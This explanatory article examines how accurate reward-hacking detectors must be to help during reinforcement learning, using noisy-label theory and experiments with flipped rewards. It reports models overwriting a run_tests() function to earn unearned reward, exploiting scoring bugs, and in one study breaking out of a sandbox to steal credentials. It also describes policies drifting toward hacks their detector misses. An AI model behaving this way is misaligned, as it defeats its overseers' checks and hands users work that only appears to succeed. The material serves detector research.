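# How accurate must a misbehaviour detector be to usefully shape training?

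## What is a misbehaviour detector, and how does it enter training?

A misbehaviour detector is a classifier that flags AI outputs that defeat the purpose of the task, such as a program that cheats on its own tests. Developers can run a detector on a finished model's outputs. They can also use it during training, so that the model learns less from flagged outputs or learns to avoid producing them. Every detector misses some misbehaviour and flags some honest work, and in training both kinds of mistake affect what the model learns. How many mistakes a detector can make and still be useful in training depends partly on what developers do with flagged outputs and partly on which outputs it misclassifies.

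### Reward hacking

Most research on such detectors concerns reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The reward is usually a proxy for what the designer wants. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the example of passing unit tests as a proxy for working code. It also describes an early case of reward hacking, in which a boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups and never finished the race.

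Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on programming puzzles. An answer earns 3.0 points if it passes all the tests and another 0.5 if the code compiles. The prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution. If the model's answer defines a function with that name, the new definition replaces the real one and the real tests never run. A wrong solution can therefore earn the full 3.5 points by defining a `run_tests()` that contains only `return`. The model found this exploit during training without being prompted or fine-tuned to do so. It also found less blatant versions, such as printing the test values without checking them, or writing incorrect tests to match its own incorrect answer.

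Much larger models behave similarly. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by the independent AI evaluator METR, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code instead of solving the problem. Models may also carry this behaviour beyond the tasks on which they learned it. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and stole credentials to get at an answer key. The checkpoint they started from never launched an unauthorised attack.

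### How rewards become updates

Many of the relevant experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. The policy, meaning the model under training seen as a source of outputs, makes several attempts at the same prompt. Each attempt is a rollout. A verifier, which is the program or model that decides whether an answer earns reward, scores them all. The algorithm then compares each rollout's reward *r* with the rest of its group to obtain an "advantage" *A*:

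*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. If every rollout in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal about the task.

Suppose a group has 16 rollouts, the number that Wong and colleagues used. Three solve the puzzle, one overwrites the tests, and twelve fail with code that compiles. The three solutions and the hack each earn 3.5, and the twelve failures each earn 0.5, so the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 1.30. Each of the four high scorers gets an advantage of +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. Training therefore reinforces the hack as strongly as each honest solution. On a harder puzzle, where all fifteen honest attempts fail, the single hack would get +3.87, because each rollout's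 reward is compared only with the rewards in its group.

### Programs, judges and probes

The verifier in this example is the test suite, and the hack works by disabling it. A detector is an additional check for whether this has happened. Researchers build detectors in three main ways.

The simplest detector is an ordinary program. It might search the answer for forbidden words or for a line that defines `run_tests()`. In one experiment in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a rule that flagged every answer that replaced the test function with one that trivially passes. By design, it flagged no other hack. Such rules are consistent and take little compute, but they cover only the misbehaviour their author foresaw.

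A language model can also act as judge. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the main judge was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model than the one being trained. Its prompt described how the evaluation worked and what reward hacking is in general terms, but not the particular loophole, and asked for a score from 0 to 10. It also warned against assuming that an answer's comments and explanations accurately described what the code does.

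An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe that Wong and colleagues applied to the coding task was trained on labelled examples of deception and similar behaviour unrelated to programming puzzles. It returned a score between 0 and 1.

Judges and probes produce scores, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but also flags more honest work, so using the same probe with different thresholds can give quite different detectors.

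### What developers do with a flag

A **penalty** subtracts reward from flagged rollouts before the algorithm computes the advantages. In the group of 16 above, a penalty of 3.0 on the hack would leave it with 0.5 points, and its advantage would drop from +1.73 to −0.48. The policy then learns to avoid what the detector flags.

**Filtering**, which some papers call screening, leaves flagged rollouts out of the update. The hack doesn't count towards the group average, and training on the task doesn't push the policy towards or away from it. The three honest solutions get advantages of +2.0 and the twelve failures get −0.5.

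**Gradient routing** confines what the model learns from flagged rollouts to parameters that developers delete after training. Ward and colleagues add two sets of new parameters to a frozen model. Unflagged rollouts update both sets, while flagged rollouts update only the set that will be deleted. Flagging a rollout does not lower its reward, so a hack that escapes detection gets no more reward than one that is caught.

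A hack that the detector misses keeps its positive advantage under all three interventions, and the resulting update can change parameters that the finished model keeps. When the detector wrongly flags an honest solution, the effect depends much more on the intervention. A penalty trains the policy away from correct work, filtering only wastes the sample, and gradient routing applies the update to parameters that will be deleted.

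### Measuring the mistakes

Suppose 1% of 10,000 rollouts misbehave, and a detector flags 90% of the misbehaving rollouts and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 90 of the 100 misbehaving rollouts and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. The usual measures of detector performance can be calculated from these counts.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | Misbehaviour that the detector does not flag | 10 rollouts |
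| False alarm | Honest work that the detector flags | 495 rollouts |
| True-positive rate (TPR), or recall | Share of misbehaving outputs that the detector flags | 90% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of honest outputs that the detector flags | 5% |
| Youden's index (J) | TPR minus FPR | 0.85 |
| Base rate | Share of all outputs that misbehave | 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged outputs that really misbehave | 90 of 585, about 15% |
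| Accuracy | Share of all outputs that the detector classifies correctly | 9,495 of 10,000, about 95% |

J is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a coin toss. It falls below 0 when the detector flags a larger share of honest work than of misbehaviour.

More than five in six flags are wrong in this example, even though the detector catches 90% of the hacks. Honest rollouts outnumber hacks by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on honest rollouts still produces more flags than a high catch rate on hacks. Precision therefore depends as much on the base rate as on the detector. If half of the 10,000 rollouts misbehaved, the same detector would flag 4,500 hacks and 250 honest rollouts, and its precision would be about 95%. The base rate can change this much within a single reinforcement learning run, because a policy that hardly ever hacks at the start may hack most of the time once it has learned how.

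A worse defect of accuracy is that a detector that never flags anything can score higher than one that does. It would classify all 9,900 honest rollouts correctly and score 99%, compared with 95% for the detector in the table, but its J is 0 and it would have no effect on training. Accuracy is still a common headline figure. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of reward hacking, reports accuracy above 93% for two off-the-shelf language models, along with other measures.

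Real detectors have the same problem. Wong and colleagues tested their deception probe on coding answers at three thresholds. Judging by their figures, a little over a third of the answers in that test set were hacks. The last column of the table below shows what the accuracy would be if TPR and FPR stayed the same but only 1% of answers were hacks.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | J | Accuracy on the test set | Accuracy at a 1% base rate |
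|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 13% | 0.8% | 0.12 | 67% | 98% |
| 0.48 | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 | 76% | 90% |
| 0.29 | 88% | 39.7% | 0.48 | 70% | 61% |

On the test set, the middle threshold has the highest accuracy. At a base rate of 1%, the strictest threshold is by far the most accurate, although it misses 87% of the hacks. J is highest for the loosest threshold in both cases, since it does not depend on the base rate. The loosest threshold is not necessarily the right choice for training, because flagging 40% of honest work could be ruinous under one intervention and tolerable under another. Accuracy alone therefore cannot settle how good a detector has to be, which depends on the TPR and FPR separately, as well as the base rate.

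Accuracy alone is enough to calculate the other measures in one situation, when a detector errs equally often on hacks and on honest work. Its accuracy then equals its TPR whatever the base rate, and J is twice the accuracy minus 1. Researchers often simulate imperfect detectors this way, by flipping a random share of correct labels. A simulated detector with 90% accuracy has a J of 0.8, one with 70% has 0.4, and one with 50% has 0. Real detectors seldom err so evenly. Their errors also tend to be systematic, meaning that they are tied to some feature of the output that a policy may learn to produce. None of the measures above reflects this.

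All of these rates depend on what counts as misbehaviour, which is not always obvious. For example, an answer may solve the puzzle correctly but also overwrite the tests. Wong and colleagues put such answers in a separate category and use "reward hacking" only for answers that pass the model's own tests but fail the real ones. Under a broader definition, some of the same detector's false alarms would count as correct detections.

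### Two meanings of "false positive"

Much of the evidence on noisy rewards comes from research on verifiers, which may compare a final answer with a reference, run a program against tests, or ask a language model for a verdict. For a verifier, "positive" means that the answer passes, which is the reverse of its meaning for a misbehaviour detector. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines a false positive as an incorrect response that earns reward and a false negative as a correct response that the verifier rejects. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) also uses "false positive" for a faulty program that passes a weak test suite.

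For a misbehaviour detector, "positive" means that an output is flagged as bad, while for a verifier it means that an answer is accepted as correct. A hack that earns reward is therefore a verifier's false positive but a detector's miss, and honest work that loses its reward is a verifier's false negative but a detector's false alarm. Confusing the two can reverse the meaning of a finding. Rad and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rate or Fate?* that "false positives are especially dangerous", by which they mean wrongly rewarded answers. A reader thinking of detectors would take the warning to be about false alarms, and might raise the detection threshold when the advice is to catch more misbehaviour. Below, "miss" always means unflagged misbehaviour and "false alarm" always means flagged honest work, whichever terms the original study used. TPR and FPR are likewise the detector's rates.

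J survives the translation intact. If a verifier rewards exactly those outputs that a detector would leave unflagged, the verifier's TPR is 1 minus the detector's FPR, and its FPR is 1 minus the detector's TPR. Subtracting one from the other gives

(1 − FPR) − (1 − TPR) = TPR − FPR,

which is the detector's J. Results that researchers state in terms of J therefore carry over from verifiers to detectors without a change of sign. The match is still only approximate, because verifiers and detectors draw their lines in different places. An honest attempt that fails is an incorrect answer, which a verifier ought to reject, but it is not misbehaviour, and a detector ought to leave it alone.

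## How much label error can learning tolerate in theory?

The theory of learning from wrong labels dates from the 1980s and mostly concerns supervised learning, in which an algorithm uses labelled examples to find a rule that predicts the labels of new ones. For a misbehaviour detector, each example is an output, its true label is 1 if the output is misbehaviour and 0 if it isn't, and the detector's flag is a noisy copy of that label. A learner can succeed with very bad labels if the errors are random and it has enough labels, but more data may not help if the errors depend on the example.

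### Random flips

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagined a customs official learning to recognise smugglers by sight. During training, the official labels each traveller by searching their luggage, but occasionally misses a smuggler's stash or finds contraband that somebody else planted. In their model, called random classification noise, each label is independently wrong with the same probability η. The official wants a rule that, with high probability, misjudges less than a fraction ε of travellers.

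With perfect labels, the official could pick any rule that fits every example. With noisy labels there may be no such rule, so Angluin and Laird pick the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. Consider a rule that misjudges a share *d* of travellers. It disagrees with a label either when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong. The expected rate of disagreement is therefore

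*d*(1 − η) + (1 − *d*)η = η + *d*(1 − 2η)

The correct rule has *d* = 0 and is expected to disagree with a share η of the labels. As long as η is below one half, this is the lowest expected disagreement of any rule. A rule with an error of at least ε is expected to disagree with at least η + ε(1 − 2η) of the labels. The gap between the two is therefore at least ε(1 − 2η), which shrinks as η approaches one half.

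The sample has to be large enough for the gap to stand out from chance variation, which shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the data needed. For *N* candidate rules and a permitted failure probability δ, Angluin and Laird's argument gives a sufficient sample size of

*m* = 2 ln(2*N*/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2η)²]

Label noise affects the amount of data needed only through the factor 1/(1 − 2η)². For a detector that errs equally often on hacks and on honest work, 1 − 2η equals its J, so the data needed grows as 1/J².

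| Share of labels flipped (η) | J | Data needed, relative to perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |
| 49% | 0.02 | 2,500 times |

At 50% error, the labels carry no information, so no amount of data is enough. The learner doesn't need to know η beforehand, because it can estimate η from the lowest rate at which any candidate rule disagrees with the labels.

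Even with enough data, a learner may not be able to find the rule in a reasonable time. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general, even for rules that only require certain features to be present. But for one useful family of logical formulas, they found an efficient method that tests the parts of a formula separately.

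### Different error rates for hacks and honest work

Most detectors err more often on one class than on the other. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) studied this case, called class-conditional noise, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. They assumed that the probability of an error depends only on whether the output misbehaves.

Let "truth" be 1 for misbehaviour and 0 for honest work, and let "flag" be 1 or 0 in the same way. The average flag is the TPR on misbehaving outputs and the FPR on honest ones. Since the TPR equals FPR + J, one formula covers both:

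E[flag | truth] = FPR + J × truth

Rearranging it gives a corrected label:

corrected label = (flag − FPR) / J

The corrected label is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true label, which is 1 for a hack and 0 for honest work. Suppose the detector has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10%, so J is 0.5. A flagged output gets a corrected label of 1.8 and an unflagged one gets −0.2. The average over many hacks is 0.6 × 1.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 1, and the average over many honest outputs is 0.1 × 1.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.

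The correction removes the bias but adds no information about any single output. Dividing by J also stretches the random variation in the flags:

Var(corrected label) = Var(flag) / J²

Averaging over *n* outputs divides this variance by *n*. As J falls, *n* has to grow as 1/J² to keep the same precision, so J = 0.5 requires about four times as much data as J = 1. J also sets the speed of reinforcement learning when errors in the reward are random.

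The figure of four is approximate because the variance of the flags depends on the base rate and the kind of error. Suppose developers want to estimate what share of outputs misbehave, using a detector with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 25%. If half of the outputs misbehave, they need exactly four times as many outputs as they would with perfect labels. If only 1% misbehave, they need about 77 times as many, because false alarms on the other 99% add so much noise to the estimate. A detector with a TPR of 50% and no false alarms has the same J, but at a 1% base rate it needs only about twice as many outputs as perfect labels would. When misbehaviour is rare, false alarms therefore increase the number of outputs needed far more than misses do, and J alone does not determine that number.

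To train a classifier, Natarajan and colleagues apply the same correction to the loss, the number that measures how bad a prediction is. Write ℓ₁ for the loss if the output really misbehaves and ℓ₀ for the loss if it is honest. The corrected losses are

flagged output: [(1 − FPR) ℓ₁ − (1 − TPR) ℓ₀] / J

unflagged output: [TPR × ℓ₀ − FPR × ℓ₁] / J

For the detector with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10%, these come to 1.8ℓ₁ − 0.8ℓ₀ and 1.2ℓ₀ − 0.2ℓ₁. Averaged over the detector's errors, they equal the loss that perfect labels would give. The method requires J to be positive, meaning that the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to less than one. This is a weak condition, since a detector that misses 80% of hacks satisfies it as long as it flags less than 20% of honest work. If the two rates add up to exactly one, the detector flags hacks and honest work equally often, and the correction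 divides by zero.

Their bound on the classifier's excess loss includes a term that is proportional to 1/J and, for linear classifiers, shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the amount of data needed again grows as 1/J².

In their experiments, the method reached 98.5% accuracy on artificial data that a straight line could separate, despite 40% of the labels being wrong. It tolerated less label noise on real datasets of fixed size. On a benchmark called Heart, which has 270 cases, accuracy was 83% with 20% of the labels flipped and 57% with 40% flipped. That increase in flipped labels lowers J from 0.6 to 0.2, so in theory learning needs nine times as much data, but the number of cases stayed the same. The theory also assumes that the two error rates are known, whereas Natarajan and colleagues chose them by cross-validation on the noisy labels. Anyone applying the same correction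 to rewards in reinforcement learning would also need a way to obtain these rates.

### Accuracy, balanced error and ranking

A developer might skip the correction and train a new classifier on the raw flags. Let *p* be the probability that an output misbehaves, given everything the classifier can observe. The probability that the detector flags it is FPR + J × *p*. This rises with *p*, so ranking outputs by their probability of being flagged also ranks them by their probability of misbehaving. The difficulty is choosing the threshold above which the classifier should label an output as misbehaviour.

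The most accurate classifier predicts misbehaviour whenever *p* is above one half. A classifier trained to predict flags as accurately as possible will instead do so whenever the probability of a flag is above one half, which means

*p* > (½ − FPR) / J

With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10%, the cutoff on *p* is 0.8, so the classifier passes an output that has a 75% chance of misbehaving. If the TPR is below 50%, even an obvious hack will probably escape a flag, and a classifier predicts the flags most accurately by never predicting one. The deception probe at its strictest threshold, with a TPR of 13%, would teach a classifier to do this. Natarajan and colleagues show that moving the cutoff for the probability of a flag to the midpoint of the FPR and the TPR, which is 35% in the first example, restores the correct rule. When the detector errs equally often on both classes, the midpoint is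 50% and no adjustment is necessary.

Balanced error, the average of a classifier's miss rate and its false-alarm rate, avoids this problem. Minimising it is the same as maximising the classifier's own J. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves that the classifier with the lowest balanced error on the noisy labels also has the lowest balanced error on the true ones.

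The reason is a short piece of algebra. Let α be the share of flagged outputs that are honest and β the share of unflagged outputs that misbehave. A new classifier that picks out a share *a* of hacks and a share *b* of honest work will pick out (1 − α)*a* + α*b* of the flagged outputs and β*a* + (1 − β)*b* of the unflagged ones. The difference between these is

(1 − α − β)(*a* − *b*)

The new classifier's true J is *a* − *b*. Measuring J against the flags shrinks it to 1 − α − β times its true value, and this factor is the same for every classifier. The classifier with the highest true J therefore also has the highest measured J, so the developer can find it without knowing α or β.

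The same holds for ranking, which researchers usually measure by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random hack scores higher than a random honest output. In the earlier example of 10,000 rollouts, 495 of the 585 flagged rollouts were honest and 10 of the 9,415 unflagged ones were hacks, so 1 − α − β is about 0.15. A new classifier with a true AUC of 0.90 would score only 0.56 against those flags. That is barely better than chance, but a better classifier would still score higher. The developer can therefore compare classifiers without knowing the error rates, but needs more data to do so because the scores are closer together.

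### Misses without false alarms

Some detectors, such as a program that searches for one known exploit, rarely flag honest work but miss many hacks. Their flags are trustworthy, but an unflagged output could be honest work or a hack the detector doesn't cover. Learning from such data is called learning from positive and unlabelled data. The label noise is class-conditional with an FPR of zero, so J equals the TPR and the probability of a flag is TPR × *p*.

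In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) faced this problem with a database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes, because biologists keep no list of proteins that are not involved. They train a classifier to predict which examples have a label, then divide its output by the TPR, the share of positive examples that have labels. They estimate the TPR by averaging the classifier's output over labelled examples held back from training, which works if the positive and negative classes do not overlap. In a simulation with a true TPR of 20%, 20 held-back examples gave an estimate of 19.3%.

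The method assumes that every positive example is equally likely to be labelled. Elkan and Noto note that progress is impossible without some assumption about which positives get labelled, but theirs is often unrealistic. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) points out that labelled positives may be the ones that are easiest to obtain or most obviously positive. Ward and colleagues' hand-written rule, for example, had a TPR of 100% on the one hack it covered and zero on every other. Dividing by an average of these two rates would not help a classifier recognise the other hacks.

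Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, analysed what happens when some of these assumptions fail. If a perfect rule exists among the candidates, a learner can cope with labels that favour some positives over others, but the number of labelled examples it needs grows as 1/*r*, where *r* is smaller the more the labelling neglects some kind of positive. If no candidate is perfect and the learner does not know the base rate, then even with randomly chosen positives it can guarantee only that its error is within a fixed multiple of the best candidate's. That multiple is the share of the more common class divided by the share of the rarer one, and Mansouri and Ben-David prove that no method can improve on it. At a base rate of 1% the multiple is 99, which makes the guarantee almost worthless for rare misbehaviour.

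### Errors that depend on the example

Real detectors are more likely to misclassify some outputs than others, a pattern called instance-dependent noise. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, studied the case where a hack and honest work that looks the same are equally likely to be mislabelled. If the chance of error is below one half for every example, the most accurate classifier on the noisy labels is also the most accurate on the true ones. If another classifier is less accurate than this one on the noisy labels, the gap can be up to 1/(1 − 2ρ) times as large on the true labels, where ρ is the highest chance of error for any example. With ρ at 45%, the gap can be up to 10 times as large.

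This kind of noise preserves the cutoff for accuracy but shifts the cutoff for balanced error by an amount that differs between examples. Class-conditional noise can shift the cutoff for accuracy but leaves the one for balanced error unchanged. A developer who doesn't know which kind of noise a detector produces therefore can't be sure that either measure is safe.

Some evidence suggests that elaborate corrections for label noise are unnecessary. *Label Noise* (2024) derives nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the excess error under label noise, and finds that training as if the labels were clean is close to the best possible strategy in the worst case. A linear classifier trained this way, on features that a network had learned without labels, achieved state-of-the-art results on a standard test of noisy image labels.

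All this depends on each example being labelled correctly more than half the time, which is a much stronger condition than a low average error rate. Angluin and Laird give a two-point example that can be adapted to detectors. Suppose every output is a hack, 10% of one kind and 90% of another, and the detector misses 60% of the first kind and 48% of the second. It then misses 49.2% of hacks overall, so the correct rule, that both kinds are hacks, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. The false rule that only the second kind is a hack disagrees with 47.2%, so it fits the labels better, and more data will only make the learner more likely to choose it.

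Even when every flip rate is below one half, finding the right rule may take too much computation. Under bounded noise, or Massart noise, an adversary can choose a different flip rate for each example, up to a ceiling η below one half. This produces no more errors on average than flipping every label with probability η, but it can be harder to learn from. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy when every label is flipped with the same probability. For bounded noise, Diakonikolas and Gouleakis (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, gave an efficient algorithm for learning halfspaces, which are rules that divide the examples with a flat boundary, but its error falls only to about η.

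Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, then proved that no efficient algorithm can do better if it belongs to the broad family of methods that use the data only through estimated averages. This limit holds even if nearly all the labels are clean and the best possible error is close to zero. It is compatible with the result on instance-dependent noise because that result concerns what a learner could infer with enough data and unlimited computation. The limit also describes the worst case, and ordinary datasets may be easier.

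Under adversarial noise, an adversary may flip any labels, up to a share η of the data, with no separate limit on each example. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that the lowest error a learner can guarantee is 2η if it must give a fixed answer for each example, and η if it may randomise its answers.

Suppose η = 5% and two candidate rules disagree about 10% of outputs. The adversary flips half of the labels on those outputs, so the data look the same whichever rule is true. A learner that commits to one rule could be wrong on all 10%, while one that tosses a coin for each disputed output will be wrong on about 5%. More data would not help, because it would show the same even split. If the label errors were random instead, a learner with enough labels could reach any accuracy even with 40% of them wrong. The 2η limit for fixed answers depends on the two rules differing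 on a single, frequently repeated example. Blanc shows that without such examples, a learner with fixed answers can also get close to η.

### Two assumptions that training can break

All of these results assume that the learner has no influence on the data. In Angluin and Laird's model, the examples come from a fixed distribution and a separate process attaches the noisy labels. Elkan and Noto likewise assume a single fixed distribution of examples, true classes and labels. Even when an adversary corrupts the data, the original data does not depend on what the learner does. Training a model against a detector can break this assumption in two ways.

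The labels may not be fixed in advance, because the policy produces a new batch of rollouts at each training step and the detector labels each batch. As the policy changes, the kinds of misbehaviour and the base rate can change too, and the detector's precision depends on the base rate. The TPR and FPR can also change if the policy's new outputs are easier or harder to classify, so a correction that was unbiased at the start of training may not stay unbiased.

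The other is that the learner may influence which errors occur. The customs official's choice of rule does not affect which suitcases the search gets wrong. In reinforcement learning, however, a hack that the detector misses keeps its reward, and training makes it more common. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, and the hacks it misses are all of one kind. If the policy comes to produce only that kind, the same detector's TPR falls to zero and its J from 0.85 to −0.05.

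Adversarial noise is the standard model closest to this situation, but it assumes that the adversary can corrupt only a share η of the examples. Blanc and colleagues cite a recent proof that, under this limit, an adversary who sees the whole clean dataset before corrupting it is no harder to handle than one who must commit to a plan before the data is drawn. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and every hack that a policy produces could be one that the detector misses.

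## What do random errors in a reward do to reinforcement learning?

The chance of a random error depends only on whether an answer is good or bad, so a policy cannot learn to cause such errors. In theory, they slow reinforcement learning without changing its direction, as long as good answers earn reward more often than bad ones. Experiments with deliberately corrupted rewards mostly agree about the direction, but the loss in performance they report ranges from almost nothing to about 30 percentage points.

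### The sign of J

Rad and colleagues derive the theoretical result for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?*. For a given prompt, the policy gives a bad answer with probability *p*. A bad answer is any incorrect one, whether a hack or an honest failure. The verifier should award 1 to good answers and 0 to bad ones, but it wrongly rewards a share *a* of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share *b* of good ones. If a detector's flags decided the reward, *a* would be its miss rate and *b* its FPR.

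Good answers then earn 1 − *b* on average and bad answers earn *a*. The difference is 1 − *a* − *b*, which is J. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for rewards of 0 and 1 depends only on their average, *q*:

*q* = (1 − *b*) − J*p*

σ(*p*) = √[*q*(1 − *q*)]

In a large group, the expected advantage of a good answer therefore exceeds that of a bad one by

J / σ(*p*)

Since σ(*p*) is positive, J alone determines which kind of answer training favours. To find how fast *p* changes, Rad and colleagues treat the policy as a single adjustable number, the log-odds of a bad answer. With learning rate η, this gives

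d*p*/d*t* = −η × J/σ(*p*) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) appears twice, once in how much training changes the log-odds and once in how much a change in the log-odds changes *p*. Both effects are small when nearly all answers are of one kind.

If J is positive, *p* falls towards 0 and the policy learns, but if J is negative, *p* rises towards 1 and the policy loses whatever ability it had. At J = 0, *p* has no systematic trend, though it still drifts because of chance differences between rollouts. If the policy never produces a good answer, *p* doesn't change at any J, because training can only reinforce answers that the policy samples. Rad and colleagues also extend the equation to many kinds of good and bad answers, and the extra terms affect how fast *p* changes but not its direction.

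### How much slower?

Rad and colleagues summarise the case of positive J as "rate, not fate". Noise changes how quickly the policy improves, but a noisy run should eventually end up where a clean one does. They estimate that J = 0.5 requires roughly twice as many steps as perfect rewards. (Their printed formula for the ratio of noisy to clean speed is upside down, giving 1/J where the equation above implies J, but the worked example is right.)

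Speed is only roughly proportional to J, because the errors also change σ(*p*). The table shows the speed that the equation predicts for three verifiers with J = 0.5, as a percentage of the speed with perfect rewards.

| Share of answers that are bad | Misjudges 25% of good and 25% of bad answers | Rejects 50% of good answers | Rewards 50% of bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 69% | 30% |
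| 50% | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 30% | 69% |

Reducing bad answers from 90% to 10% takes about 2.4 times as many steps with the first verifier as with perfect rewards, and about twice as many with the other two. So the estimate of double is reasonably accurate over a whole run, though it can be well off at any one point.

Which kind of error harms training more depends on how good the policy already is. While most answers are bad, wrongly rewarding bad answers does more damage, because those rewards outnumber the few that good answers earn. Once most answers are good, wrongly rejecting good answers does more damage, because those rejections outnumber the correct ones.

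### The coding experiment

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each answer with a test suite, then flipped the verdicts at random, with separate probabilities for correct and incorrect answers. Each group had eight rollouts, training lasted 1,410 steps, and the results are averages over five runs. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

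| J | Bad answers wrongly rewarded | Good answers wrongly rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model improved whenever J was positive, hardly changed at J = 0 and collapsed when J was slightly negative, which supports the predicted boundary. The experiment provides less evidence about "rate, not fate", because every noisy run was still behind the clean one when training stopped. Rad and colleagues leave open whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

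At J = 0.3, wrongly rewarding bad answers did more harm than wrongly rejecting good ones. The equation predicts this for a model that fails most of the time. If every problem had a success rate of 13%, training would run at 52% of its error-free speed when the verifier rejected 70% of good answers, and at 23% when it rewarded 70% of bad ones. In groups of eight the difference is smaller, 33% against 27%, because a verifier that rejects so many good answers gives most groups no reward, and those groups provide no training signal. Rad and colleagues link the result to the end of training, when the remaining error should shrink as 1/*t*² if the verifier never rejects a good answer and as 1/*t* if it sometimes does. But that would favour the verifier that never rejects good answers, which did worse at J = 0.3.

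The equation predicts that at J = −0.1 the policy will move at less than a tenth of the clean speed, but it collapsed much faster than that. One possible reason is that a deteriorating model writes longer answers, and the training software gave no reward to answers over the length limit. This may have pushed the real J further below zero.

### Similar noise, different losses

Three other groups of researchers flipped rewards at random and reached quite different conclusions about how much it matters.

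In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems with PPO. This older algorithm compares each reward with a second model's prediction instead of a group average. They flipped rewards by question, so every rollout on an affected question received the wrong reward. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, started at 5% and peaked at 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. Training failed with 50% of questions flipped, where J is 0.

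Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. In most runs, they inverted the results for a whole group of rollouts at once. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score late in training was within 1 point of the clean runs. It was 2 points lower at 30%, and fell sharply once 40% of groups were inverted. These figures are imprecise because there were only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

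*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) flipped rewards separately for each response. It mostly used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. Scores on maths problems fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

| Experiment | Errors | J | Clean score | Noisy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40% of questions flipped | 0.2 | 75.9 | 72.0 |
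| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 30% of groups flipped | 0.4 | 89.0 | 87.0 |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 10% of rollouts flipped | 0.8 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 30% of bad answers rewarded, 40% of good ones rejected | 0.3 | 52.8 | 52.6 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 30% of bad answers rewarded, 40% of good ones rejected | 0.3 | 52.2 | 24.9 |
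| El Mansouri and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | 40% of bad answers rewarded, 50% of good ones rejected | 0.1 | 65.7 | 35.0 |

The scores come from different tasks, and some are peaks while others are averages or final results, so the useful comparisons are mostly within a row. Even so, J clearly doesn't predict the size of the loss. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, flipping 10% of individual rollouts lowered the score more than flipping 30% of whole groups. El Mansouri and colleagues found that identical error rates barely lowered one model's score but cut another's by more than half.

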